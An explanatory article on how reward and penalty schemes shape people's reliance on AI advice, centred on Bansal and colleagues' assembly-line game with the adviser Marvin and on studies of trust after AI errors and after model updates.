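# How Rewards and Penalties Shape Whether People Learn to Trust AI Advice

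## Payoffs, break-even reliability and calibrated trust

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has marked a suspicious spot, a loan officer sees a predicted risk of default beside an application, or someone with a legal question decides whether to act on a chatbot's reply. The recommendation is sometimes wrong, and usually the person cannot be sure when. Researchers mostly study how people handle this by recruiting volunteers to make a series of small decisions with advice from an AI.

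Many of these experiments pay participants according to their results. The gain for a right answer, the loss for a wrong one and the payoff for not using the advice determine how reliable the adviser must be to be worth following. They also determine how much a person can gain by learning where the adviser fails.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Reliance is whether a person follows advice, which an experimenter can observe directly. Trust is the person's expectation that the adviser will be right, which researchers have to infer from what people report, how they bet or what they choose. Researchers studying autopilots and industrial control systems made this distinction long before chatbots. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They treated reliance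 as behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on. In an experiment with fixed payoffs, the goal is already settled, so trust comes down to the probability a person assigns to the recommendation being right.

People can also rely more on a source they trust less. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) thought human instructors and teaching assistants knew the subject better than AI did, but they relied more on AI, partly because of social barriers to asking a person.

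Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Lee and See call these "misuse" and "disuse" and discuss older cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured such errors and found that high trust scores on a questionnaire do not show whether people can tell right advice from wrong. Someone may trust a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

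Trust is calibrated when it matches the adviser's actual reliability, both overall and for each kind of case. Suppose an adviser is right in 95% of familiar cases and 20% of unusual ones, and four cases in five are familiar. Its overall reliability is 80%. A person who expects it to be right 80% of the time on every case is correct on average, but underestimates it on familiar cases and greatly overestimates it on unusual ones. That person's trust lacks what Lee and See call "resolution," the degree to which trust rises and falls with the system's capability.

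Judging reliance by counting the wrong recommendations people accept and the right ones they reject can label sensible decisions as mistakes, as *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, the person should plainly follow the AI, yet doing so counts as overreliance whenever the AI errs. Similarly, if two loan applications are identical on paper and come with identical advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults, the same decision counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by what a person could expect beforehand. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach. It measures reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compares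 this with the reliance of a decision-maker who maximises expected payoff. Counting errors is still useful because they are easy to observe, but it doesn't show whether following the advice was a mistake at the time, which depends on the payoffs.

### Advice against a safe option

The expected value of a choice is its average payoff, weighted by the probability of each outcome. A payoff table lists what the person gains or loses for each combination of choice and outcome. In the simplest case, the person either accepts the AI's recommendation or takes a safe option, whose known payoff does not depend on whether the AI is right. Let *G* be the reward for a right answer, *L* the penalty for a wrong one and *V* the value of the safe option.

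| Choice | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the recommendation | +*G* | −*L* |
| Take the safe option | *V* | *V* |

If the AI is right with probability *p*, accepting has an expected value of *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as *p*(*G* + *L*) − *L*. Accepting is at least as good as the safe option when

*p*(*G* + *L*) − *L* ≥ *V*, that is, when *p* ≥ (*L* + *V*) / (*G* + *L*).

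The fraction on the right is the break-even reliability. In a game from *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a right answer earns 4 cents, a wrong one costs 16 cents and declining earns nothing. The break-even reliability is therefore 16/20, or 0.80, and following an adviser that is right three times in four loses an average of 1 cent per decision. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) uses a symmetric scheme. If a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one costs 10 cents, the break-even reliability falls to 10/20, or 0.50, and following the same adviser earns an average of 5 cents per decision.

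Multiplying every entry in the table by ten, or adding the same amount to every entry, doesn't change the threshold. Researchers who score language models use the same arithmetic. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), models receive rules under which a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1, 3 or 4 points. The break-even probabilities are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.80. A rewording of the 3-point rule has no penalty and gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The break-even probability is still 0.75, because the reworded table is the original with 3 points added to each entry and the result divided by four. A designer can also calculate the penalty from the desired threshold. If the reward is 1 and the safe option is worth 0, a threshold of *t* requires a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), which is the scoring rule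 in *Answer or Abstain* (2026).

### Advice against one's own judgement

Often there is no safe option, because someone has to read the scan or decide the loan. The alternative to the AI's answer is the person's own, which takes work and may also be wrong. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) models this choice. The person either accepts the AI's recommendation or ignores it and solves the task. Solving the task gives the right answer with probability *q* and takes effort λ, the time and mental work involved, expressed in the same units as the payoff. The reward and penalty for the final answer are the same whether it came from the person or the AI.

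| Choice | Final answer is right | Final answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the recommendation | *G* | −*L* |
| Solve the task oneself | *G* − λ | −*L* − λ |

Accepting is worth *p*(*G* + *L*) − *L*, as before. Solving is worth *q*(*G* + *L*) − *L* − λ. The penalty −*L* stands in both expressions and drops out of the comparison, which leaves

*p* ≥ *q* − λ / (*G* + *L*).

Bansal and colleagues fixed the reward at 1, so the denominator in their version is 1 plus the penalty. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) let the reward vary too and derived the form given here. If solving the task took no effort, the person should go with whichever is right more often, their own answer or the AI's. Effort lowers the reliability the AI needs by an amount that depends on the size of the effort relative to the total stake *G* + *L*, the difference in payoff between being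 right and being wrong.

A larger penalty therefore has quite different effects depending on the alternative. The table below compares a safe option worth zero with the judgement of a person who is right 90% of the time and puts 2 cents' worth of effort into solving the problem.

| Reward and penalty (cents) | Break-even against a safe option | Break-even against own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| +10 / −10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
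| +4 / −16 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| +4 / −36 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| +4 / −96 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

As the penalty grows, the reliability the AI needs to beat the safe option rises towards certainty. The reliability it needs to beat the person's own judgement rises only towards 0.90, the person's own accuracy, because the 2 cents of effort become smaller relative to the stake. This threshold stays below certainty because a heavier penalty makes the person's own mistakes more costly as well as the AI's. The +10/−10 and +4/−16 schemes have the same threshold in the right-hand column, despite being far apart in the middle one, because each puts 20 cents between right and wrong. Replacing *V* in the safe-option formula with the value of solving gives the same result, since *V* then falls as *L* rises, which largely offsets the effect of the larger penalty. If the person can also decline at no cost, the AI's reliability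 must exceed the higher of the two thresholds.

A sensible person will therefore sometimes defer to an AI that is less accurate than they are. At +4/−16, the 90%-accurate person in the table is better off accepting an adviser that is right 82% of the time, because the extra eight points of accuracy from working independently are worth 1.6 cents and the effort costs 2 cents. Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance, using the word to cover more than following wrong advice, and point out that it can happen without any error of reasoning or misjudgement of the AI. Higher stakes reduce it and a bonus for correct independent work can offset it, but it disappears only when effort costs nothing. Accepting a mediocre adviser therefore does not by itself show that people trust it too much.

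The model makes the strong assumptions that the person is equally accurate on every case, takes the AI's stated confidence as its true chance of being right, and picks whichever option has the higher expected value. Bansal and colleagues expected real users to blend the AI's answer with their own reasoning, and warned that accepting every confident recommendation without further thought can be dangerous in practice because systems fail in unforeseen ways. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) raises the more basic objection that such calculations need a complete list of outcomes and their values, which many decisions lack. In its example, a hiker at a fork, with a storm approaching, follows an AI's recommendation to take the shorter path. The path is shorter but has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The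 AI was right about distance, but distance was not all that mattered. Experimenters who write the payoff table avoid this problem, but only by studying decisions whose outcomes and values are specified in advance.

### When losses weigh more than gains

Both thresholds give a cent lost the same weight as a cent gained. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. If losses count double, the 16-cent penalty weighs as much as 32 cents, and the break-even reliability against a safe option worth zero rises from 0.80 to 32/36, or 0.89. Someone who knew that an adviser was right 85% of the time would then prefer the safe option to following its advice.

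Double is close to the average in the literature. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean weight of 1.955. It is doubtful that people weigh a few cents this way. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, argued that the usual way of measuring loss aversion inflates it, for instance by offering gambles whose losses are mostly smaller than their gains, so that even random answers look like loss aversion. In five studies with 2,001 participants, they balanced the gambles and shuffled their order. They found no loss aversion for small amounts, very weak loss aversion when losses averaged $40 (a weight of 1.16) and clearer loss aversion at $100 (1.54). By contrast, *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* reported weights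 between 1.25 and 1.45 both at low stakes and at stakes 200 times as high, although all the sums were hypothetical. Weights between 1 and 1.45 would put the threshold in the +4/−16 game between 0.80 and 0.85, so 0.89 is probably too high for people playing for cents.

Loss aversion can also create different thresholds for payoff tables that differ only by a constant. If losses count double, the rule of 1 point for a right answer and 3 off for a wrong one has a threshold of 6/7, about 0.86, while its penalty-free rewording stays at 0.75. When the alternative is one's own judgement, extra weight on losses acts like a larger penalty. For the 90%-accurate person at +4/−16, doubling the weight on losses moves the threshold from 0.80 to 0.84, and no amount of loss aversion can push it past 0.90.

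Risk aversion is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same expected value, and it can occur even when every possible outcome is a gain. It also means that the AI must be more reliable before a person will give up a safe option to follow its advice. In the standard theory, each extra unit of wealth is worth slightly less than the last, so risk aversion should hardly affect choices when only a few cents are at stake.

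### What calibrated trust is worth

The payoff table also determines how much people lose by not knowing when the adviser fails. The adviser in the earlier example is right in 95% of familiar cases and 20% of unusual ones, and four in five cases are familiar. At +4/−16 with a safe option worth zero, accepting everything earns nothing on average, because overall reliability is exactly at break-even, and declining everything also earns nothing. But accepting advice earns an average of 3 cents on a familiar case and loses 12 on an unusual one. A person who accepts only the familiar cases therefore averages 2.4 cents per case, all of it from knowing where the adviser fails.

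At +10/−10, the same adviser's reliability is well above break-even, and a person who accepts all its advice earns 6 cents per case. Declining the unusual cases raises this to 7.2 cents. Someone who never notices a pattern in the errors therefore still earns five-sixths as much as someone who perfectly distinguishes the unusual cases from the rest, so earnings are a poor measure of whether people have learned when to trust the adviser.

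## The assembly-line game: four cents for a right answer, minus sixteen for a wrong one

Earnings are better evidence of learning when people who ignore the pattern in an adviser's errors earn nothing. Bansal and colleagues designed a game with this property and used it in *Beyond Accuracy* to compare simple, complex and random patterns of error. The game runs on CAJA, their open-source web platform for studying how people learn when an AI is likely to be wrong. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the game to study what happens when a developer replaces the AI with a more accurate version that makes different mistakes.

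### How the game works

Box-like objects come down an assembly line one at a time, and the player has to label each one "defective" or "not defective". An AI adviser named Marvin recommends a label. The player either accepts it or presses a "compute" button, which always finds the correct label. The game then gives feedback and updates the player's score. A standard game has 100 objects. The researchers recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them an average of $20 an hour.

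Players can see some of an object's features, such as its shape, colour and size, but not its contents, while Marvin has access to all of its features. The game assigns the correct labels at random, so nobody can learn to do the inspection. Marvin's mistakes, however, follow a rule, called an error boundary, that separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. For example, Marvin might be wrong about every blue square object and right about everything else. Since some features may be easier to notice than others, different players faced different versions of the same kind of rule, such as blue squares for one person and red circles for another.

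The researchers chose an artificial task because a study of doctors or judges might mostly measure differences in professional experience, and because they could not control a real system's performance. According to Bansal's dissertation, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (2021), which includes both papers, players knew from the start that Marvin was right 80% of the time. They also knew the payoffs, so they mainly had to learn the error boundary.

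| Choice | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| Compute | 0 | 0 |

The researchers chose this table partly to imitate high-stakes decisions, in which a mistake does much more harm than a correct decision does good. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a short workshop version of the update paper, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give a second reason. Always accepting and always computing both have an expected value of zero, so a player can expect to earn something only by learning when to trust Marvin.

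The "compute" button always gives the right label but pays nothing. The researchers describe it as a stand-in for a person who does the task perfectly but gives up something to do so. The zero payoff is equivalent to the usual 4 cents for a right answer minus 4 cents' worth of effort. Outside the game, a person's own judgement can also be wrong.

### Why blind strategies earn nothing

A player who accepts everything earns an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents a round. Accepting half the recommendations at random also earns nothing on average. If Marvin's errors come in random order, the same is true of any other strategy that ignores the objects' features, such as computing for five rounds after every mistake. A player who knows the error boundary accepts the 80% of recommendations that are right and computes the rest, which earns an average of 3.2 cents a round, or $3.20 over 100 rounds.

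Changing the penalty changes how much of that sum depends on knowing the boundary. The table below keeps Marvin's accuracy at 80% and the reward at 4 cents. The last column shows how much more a player earns by knowing the boundary than by using the better of the two blind strategies.

| Penalty (cents) | Accept everything | Compute everything | Know the boundary | Gain from knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
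| 4 | 2.4 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 36 | −4.0 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

With a 4-cent penalty, a player who learns nothing about the boundary can still earn three-quarters of the maximum by accepting every recommendation. Raising the penalty to 16 cents makes knowing the boundary worth four times as much, even though the best possible score stays the same. Raising it above 16 cents would not increase that value, because a player who doesn't know the boundary can compute every time instead.

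For an adviser with accuracy *a*, a reward *G* and a penalty *L*, the gain from knowing the boundary is the smaller of (1 − *a*)*L* and *aG*. The first is what the player saves by avoiding every wrong recommendation, and the second is everything there is to earn. They are equal when

*L* = *G* · *a* / (1 − *a*).

This is also the penalty at which accepting everything earns zero on average, because the break-even reliability equals the adviser's average accuracy. With a 4-cent reward, the penalty is 16 cents for an adviser that is right 80% of the time, 36 cents at 90% and 76 cents at 95%. The zero-value baseline therefore uses the smallest penalty that makes knowing where Marvin fails as valuable as it can be for a given reward. A heavier penalty would only make that more expensive to learn.

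The two blind strategies have the same average payoff but differ in risk. A player who computes everything is certain to finish on zero. Accepting everything has a standard deviation of 8 cents a round, or 80 cents over 100 rounds if Marvin's errors are independent, so a player who does this could easily finish a dollar up or down. Anyone averse to risk or losses would therefore prefer to compute until they had some idea of the boundary.

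How much such a cautious player could learn depends on whether pressing "compute" reveals if Marvin was right. The two papers and the dissertation don't specify this. *Beyond Accuracy* describes the button as a way to get the right label, which a player could compare with Marvin's recommendation if both were shown. But it also says the feedback is based on the player's final decision, and computing pays zero whether Marvin was right or wrong. If the game hid the answer, players could learn about Marvin only by risking 16 cents, and a player who mistakenly distrusted Marvin on red objects and always pressed "compute" for them would never see evidence that Marvin was reliable on them.

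### What players learned

Bansal and colleagues measured learning by regret, the difference between what a player earned in a round and what someone who knew Marvin's error boundary would have earned. Average regret fell as the game went on and, according to the dissertation, converged to zero for most players. Regret was higher in rounds when Marvin was wrong, partly because accepting a wrong recommendation costs 16 cents compared with the best choice, while computing when Marvin is right costs only 4.

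The zero-value baseline makes falling regret much more informative. Accepting everything, computing everything, and randomly mixing the two all leave an average regret of 3.2 cents a round, so players can reduce it only by responding to the objects' features. If the penalty had been 4 cents, players who began by computing and gradually switched to accepting everything would have cut their average regret from 3.2 cents to 0.8 without noticing anything about Marvin's errors.

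The paper follows one player through 100 rounds in which Marvin was wrong about small circles of any colour. After losing money on a small red circle, the player began to compute for those. She then accepted several wrong recommendations about small blue circles before learning to compute for them too. A later mistake on another small red circle lost her more money. From then on she computed for every small circle and made the best choice every time. She made most of her wrong decisions before round 45.

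Her first rule was too narrow, because it covered only small red circles. Rules can also be too broad, as when a player computes for all small objects. The payoff table determines which is worse. Suppose 20% of the objects are small circles, half of them red, and another 20% are small squares. At +4/−16, avoiding only small red circles earns 1.6 cents a round, and avoiding all small objects earns 2.4. At +4/−4, the narrow rule earns more, 2.8 cents compared with 2.4 for the broad one. When the penalty is heavy, players therefore do better to be suspicious of too many objects than too few while they work out the exact rule.

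Inferring a player's beliefs from a series of choices takes some guesswork, and the paper says only that the player "presumably" learned from her earlier mistake. Bansal reports more direct evidence. The researchers asked players when they thought Marvin was wrong and classified the answers as correct, partly correct, unsure or wrong, without looking at the players' scores. Players who described the boundary correctly scored highest, followed by those who were partly correct. This doesn't prove that knowing the boundary caused the higher scores, since more attentive people might do better at both. But it is hard to see how a player could consistently earn money in this game without knowing it.

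The way the researchers filtered participants weakens the evidence. They hired 25 workers for each condition and removed the quarter with the lowest scores, to exclude people who weren't taking part seriously, which left about 19 per condition. This also removed anyone who tried hard but failed to find the boundary, because their scores would look much like those of someone clicking at random.

Removing low scorers would also raise the average even if scores differed only by luck. If every player accepted all of Marvin's advice and Marvin's errors were independent, scores over 50 rounds would have a standard deviation of about 57 cents, and dropping the lowest quarter would lift the average from zero to about 24 cents. The actual scores were well above that. When Marvin's errors depended on two features and players could see between three and six, average scores over the last 50 rounds were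 between roughly $0.70 and $1.40, out of a possible $1.60, so the remaining players had clearly learned something. The results are weaker evidence of how many people can learn an AI's error boundary, because even if every remaining player eventually chose correctly, that could be as few as three-quarters of those recruited.

### Simple and complex errors

An error boundary can be harder to learn because the rule is more complicated or because there are more features to consider. In Bansal and colleagues' study, players scored higher when the rule had one clause, such as "red and square", than when it had two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose, since more rules were possible.

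Adding conditions to a single clause had the opposite effect. For a given number of visible features, players did better when Marvin was wrong about "small blue squares" than when it was wrong about "blue squares". The paper attributes this to the errors becoming more specific. But a more specific rule usually also covers fewer objects. If every feature had two equally likely values, a rule with two conditions would cover a quarter of the objects and one with six would cover one in 64. With the six-condition rule, Marvin would be right 98% of the time, and a player who always accepted its advice would earn about 3.7 cents a round.

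The paper doesn't report whether the researchers adjusted the mix of objects to keep Marvin's accuracy at 80% in every condition. If they didn't, people may have scored higher with more specific rules partly because Marvin was right more often, not just because those rules were easier to learn. The same uncertainty affects the comparison between one clause and two, because an extra clause adds errors unless the researchers made the objects it covers rarer.

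### Random errors and weak incentives

Real AI systems rarely fail on every case of one kind and succeed on all others. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why errors may look random to a user. The developer may have chosen a simpler model that gets some borderline cases wrong, the AI may use information the user can't see, or the outcome may be partly unpredictable. To study this, they varied the probability that Marvin was wrong about objects that fitted the rule's description and about objects that didn't.

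In three conditions, Marvin was always right in cases outside the rule and wrong in 100%, 85% or 70% of cases inside it. The share of players who chose correctly rose over time in all three, and the fitted trend approached 100%. In a fourth condition, Marvin was wrong in 85% of cases inside the rule and 15% of cases outside it, and the share of correct choices stayed close to 50% throughout the game. The researchers concluded that people find it hard to learn an error boundary when mistakes occur on both sides of it.

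However, the fourth condition also gave players much less reason to learn. Outside the rule, accepting earned only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents in the other conditions. The table below shows the effect on a whole game in cents per round, assuming that 20% of objects fall inside the rule.

| Marvin's error rate inside / outside the rule | Accept everything | Follow the rule | Gain over the best blind strategy |
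|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 85% / 0% | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 70% / 0% | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 85% / 15% | −1.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Someone who worked out the rule in the fourth condition could expect to earn 80 cents over 100 rounds, compared with $3.20 when Marvin's errors followed the rule exactly. Whatever the size of the group inside the rule, following it can never earn more than 1 cent a round on average, because an accepted recommendation is worth only that much.

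A player could also know the rule and still reasonably decline to use it. Outside the rule Marvin was right 85% of the time, only just above the break-even reliability of 80%. A person who weighs losses about 1.42 times as heavily as gains would prefer to compute there too, and research on small sums suggests a range of 1 to 1.45. Players also couldn't learn quickly from experience whether accepting was worthwhile. Earnings from accepting outside the rule have a standard deviation of about 7 cents a round, so a player would need about 200 acceptances to distinguish an average gain of 1 cent from zero with reasonable confidence, and the game had only 100 rounds.

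Randomness probably makes the rule harder to find. A player who sees Marvin fail on a large red circle can't tell whether the failure is part of a pattern or an occasional error outside it. The experiment can't separate this difficulty from the weak incentive, because both changed at once. In the update paper, the researchers divided each score by the score of the best possible strategy. This adjusts for the smaller amount players could earn, but not for its effect on their motivation.

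A fairer comparison would adjust the payoffs to match each pattern of errors. If the rule covered 20% of objects, Marvin's overall accuracy in the fourth condition would be 71%. With a reward of about 8.3 cents and a penalty of about 20.3 cents, always accepting Marvin's answer would again average zero, and following the rule would earn 3.2 cents a round. If players still failed to learn, the randomness of Marvin's errors would be a more likely cause.

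In the condition with a 70% error rate inside the rule, fewer than half of the players trusted Marvin in rounds when it was right. The researchers took this as a sign that randomness made trust difficult. Declining a correct recommendation is a costly mistake for objects outside the rule. But accepting a recommendation inside the rule loses an average of 10 cents, so a player should decline it even though Marvin will be right 30% of the time. Declining in those rounds is therefore not evidence of mistrust.

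### When Marvin becomes more accurate

Once people have learned where an AI fails, improving it can make their knowledge out of date. Bansal and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who uses a system that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor, unaware of the change, may make worse decisions about them.

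To test this, the researchers extended the assembly-line game to 150 rounds and replaced Marvin halfway through with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. The error boundary stayed the same for one group of players. A second group received a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. For example, if Marvin had been wrong about all blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. A third group received an incompatible update, which was as accurate as the compatible one but wrong about some objects that the earlier version had got right.

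Compatible updates improved players' scores. Incompatible ones lowered them below what the researchers expected with no update, as players had to learn a new boundary. According to Bansal, the researchers extrapolated the no-update score from the earlier 100-round games instead of running 150 rounds with an unchanged Marvin. They assumed that players had stopped improving by round 75. If players would have continued to improve, the incompatible update lowered scores by more than the comparison suggests.

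The payoffs help to explain why an incompatible update is so harmful. A player who has learned the original boundary perfectly earns 3.2 cents a round. After a compatible update, the old rule still earns 3.2 cents, and learning the new, narrower boundary adds at most 0.2. After an incompatible update in which all the new errors fall on objects for which the player trusts Marvin, the player computes for 20% of objects, correctly accepts 65% and wrongly accepts 15%. The player's earnings fall to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents a round, even though Marvin has become more accurate.

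After the update, accepting every recommendation also no longer averaged zero. At 85% accuracy, it earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent a round, five times as much as a player using the outdated rule earned. In the last 75 rounds, someone who had learned nothing about Marvin could therefore do better than someone who had learned the old boundary perfectly. The advantage of knowing the current boundary over accepting everything also fell, from 3.2 cents a round to 2.4. A higher score is therefore weaker evidence of learning after round 75 than before it. Keeping the average for accepting everything at zero would have required raising the penalty to about 22.7 cents when the update happened.

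The researchers also checked whether ordinary retraining produces incompatible updates. They trained models to predict whether a convict would reoffend, a hospital patient would die or a borrower would fail to repay. They then retrained the models with 5,000 examples instead of 200 and calculated a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also got right. The new models performed better in every case, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for predicting hospital deaths, where the new model got wrong 60% of the cases that the old model had got right.

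Developers can reduce this problem by adding a training penalty for mistakes on examples that the old model got right. In the researchers' tests, this made new models considerably more compatible with the old ones with little loss in performance, although increasing compatibility further eventually reduced accuracy. When people have to learn an AI's weaknesses from experience, a slightly less accurate but more compatible model may therefore be the better choice.

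### What the game leaves out

CAJA lets researchers change the penalty for mistakes, but every experiment in the two papers and Bansal's dissertation used the same payoffs of +4 and −16 cents. The dissertation says the researchers found that these payoffs gave players a good incentive to learn Marvin's errors. The arithmetic supports this, but no group played with a smaller penalty, so the experiments can't show how much the payoffs contributed. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal and colleagues later made the penalty for mistakes a setting in the training of an AI. They tested the method by calculating expected results on existing datasets, using a model of how people behave instead of paid players.

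The penalty in the table is also the same 16 cents whether Marvin passes a defective object or rejects a sound one. In a real factory, the first mistake might injure a customer, while the second might waste a few dollars. People may respond to the two differently even when the costs are equal. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, note that earlier research on automated warnings found that missed dangers and false alarms had different effects. It was unclear whether this was because one kind of error was easier to notice or because it damaged trust more, so they investigated the question using a simulated task of avoiding drone collisions.

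### More recent work on patterns of error

Researchers have followed up only part of this work. As recently as July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors* noted that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors. One of the closest recent experiments looks at the "jagged frontier", the tendency of modern AI to fail at some tasks that people find easy while succeeding at others that they find hard. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether failures on easy tasks put people off more than failures on hard ones.

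They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Each person saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. The best strategy under this method is to bid exactly what the chance is worth, so someone who is sure that the tool has a 60% chance of success should bid 30 cents.

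Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. If people cared only about expected earnings, these bids would imply chances of success of 54%, 48% and 42%, while the tool had succeeded on 90%, 70% and 50% of the examples. People therefore bid less when they saw more failures, but their bids fell much less than the examples would justify. Some of the gap may be sensible, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted they could do it well.

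Bids differed little depending on which diagrams the tool got wrong. They averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that people don't especially dislike an AI for failing at easy things. We can't tell whether they learned which diagrams the tool fails on, because the main tests compared average bids across tasks. Someone who saw the tool fail on all five simple diagrams and succeed on all five complex ones, and learned this perfectly, would bid almost nothing for simple diagrams and almost 50 cents for complex ones. Their average would be about 25 cents, the same as that of someone who noticed only that the tool fails half the time and bid 25 cents for everything.

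Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reactions depend on how closely an AI's errors match their expectations and how clearly they can see the pattern. A calculator's abilities are unlike a person's, but people use one without hesitation because they know what it can do. The researchers propose experiments that separately vary how easy the pattern is to learn and how hard the tasks are. CAJA already lets experimenters vary how easy the pattern is to learn, but its coloured shapes give people no reason to expect errors on one kind of object more than another. A real user, by contrast, may start with strong expectations that turn out to be wrong.

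*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates what can happen without a zero-value baseline. The experiment tested different ways of presenting advice from an AI that combines several kinds of data and is right 75% of the time. The presentation changed how often people followed the advice but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. Groups that followed it more often still made more correct decisions, because most of the advice was right. When people overrode the AI, the advice they rejected was more than twice as likely to be right as wrong. Overriding at random would give a ratio of three to one, so people may have been only slightly better than chance at choosing when to override.

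Players of the assembly-line game also receive feedback that many users of AI never get. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time if it had been consistently right and 21% if it had been consistently wrong. Without the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, with no reliable difference between them. These participants only had to notice whether the chatbot was generally right or wrong, which is much easier than learning that it fails on small circles.

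## How trust changes after errors, and what an override hides

People learn how reliable an adviser is by seeing how its recommendations turn out. Their conclusions depend on how strongly they react to errors and whether they also see the outcomes of advice they rejected.

### Betting on an AI's answers

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied how people react when an AI is confidently wrong. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The questions had made-up premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants judged whether the AI was right and bet up to 10 cents on that judgement. They then found out whether the AI was right, and won or lost the amount they had bet.

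On normal questions, the AI was right 70% of the time and its confidence was a useful guide, ranging from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. A control group saw only normal questions. A second group saw ten of them, then five wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal questions. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged the AI correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%. After the errors, it earned 4.0 cents a question, compared with 5.2 for the control group. A third group saw five right answers with only 10% to 40% confidence. Its bets fell less, but it earned only 4.2 cents a question.

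In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 (cents) | Average bet after question 40 (cents) | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 86% | 90% |
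| 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 72% | 84% |

A single confidently wrong answer had no clear effect. After five such answers, participants still bet 1.5 cents less than the control group in the last 20 questions of the game, even though they judged the AI almost as accurately. The average session took less than seven minutes, so we can't tell whether the loss of trust would have lasted until the next day.

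It was reasonable for participants to cut their bets sharply right after the errors. In the first ten questions, a typical participant saw two or three answers with confidence between 70% and 85%, all of them right. Two or three of the five errors then fell in the same range. By the end of the game, about 14 answers in that range would have been right and two or three wrong, or 85% right, so participants had good reason to raise their bets again.

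The equal rewards and penalties make it harder to use bets as a measure of trust. To maximise expected earnings, participants should have bet the full 10 cents whenever they thought their judgement was more likely right than wrong. The group that judged the AI correctly 78% of the time could have earned 5.6 cents a question this way, more than the control group actually earned. Smaller bets may therefore reflect caution about losing money as well as lower trust. Participants could also bet that the AI was wrong, so a large bet shows confidence in their own judgement of the AI, whether or not they expected it to be right.

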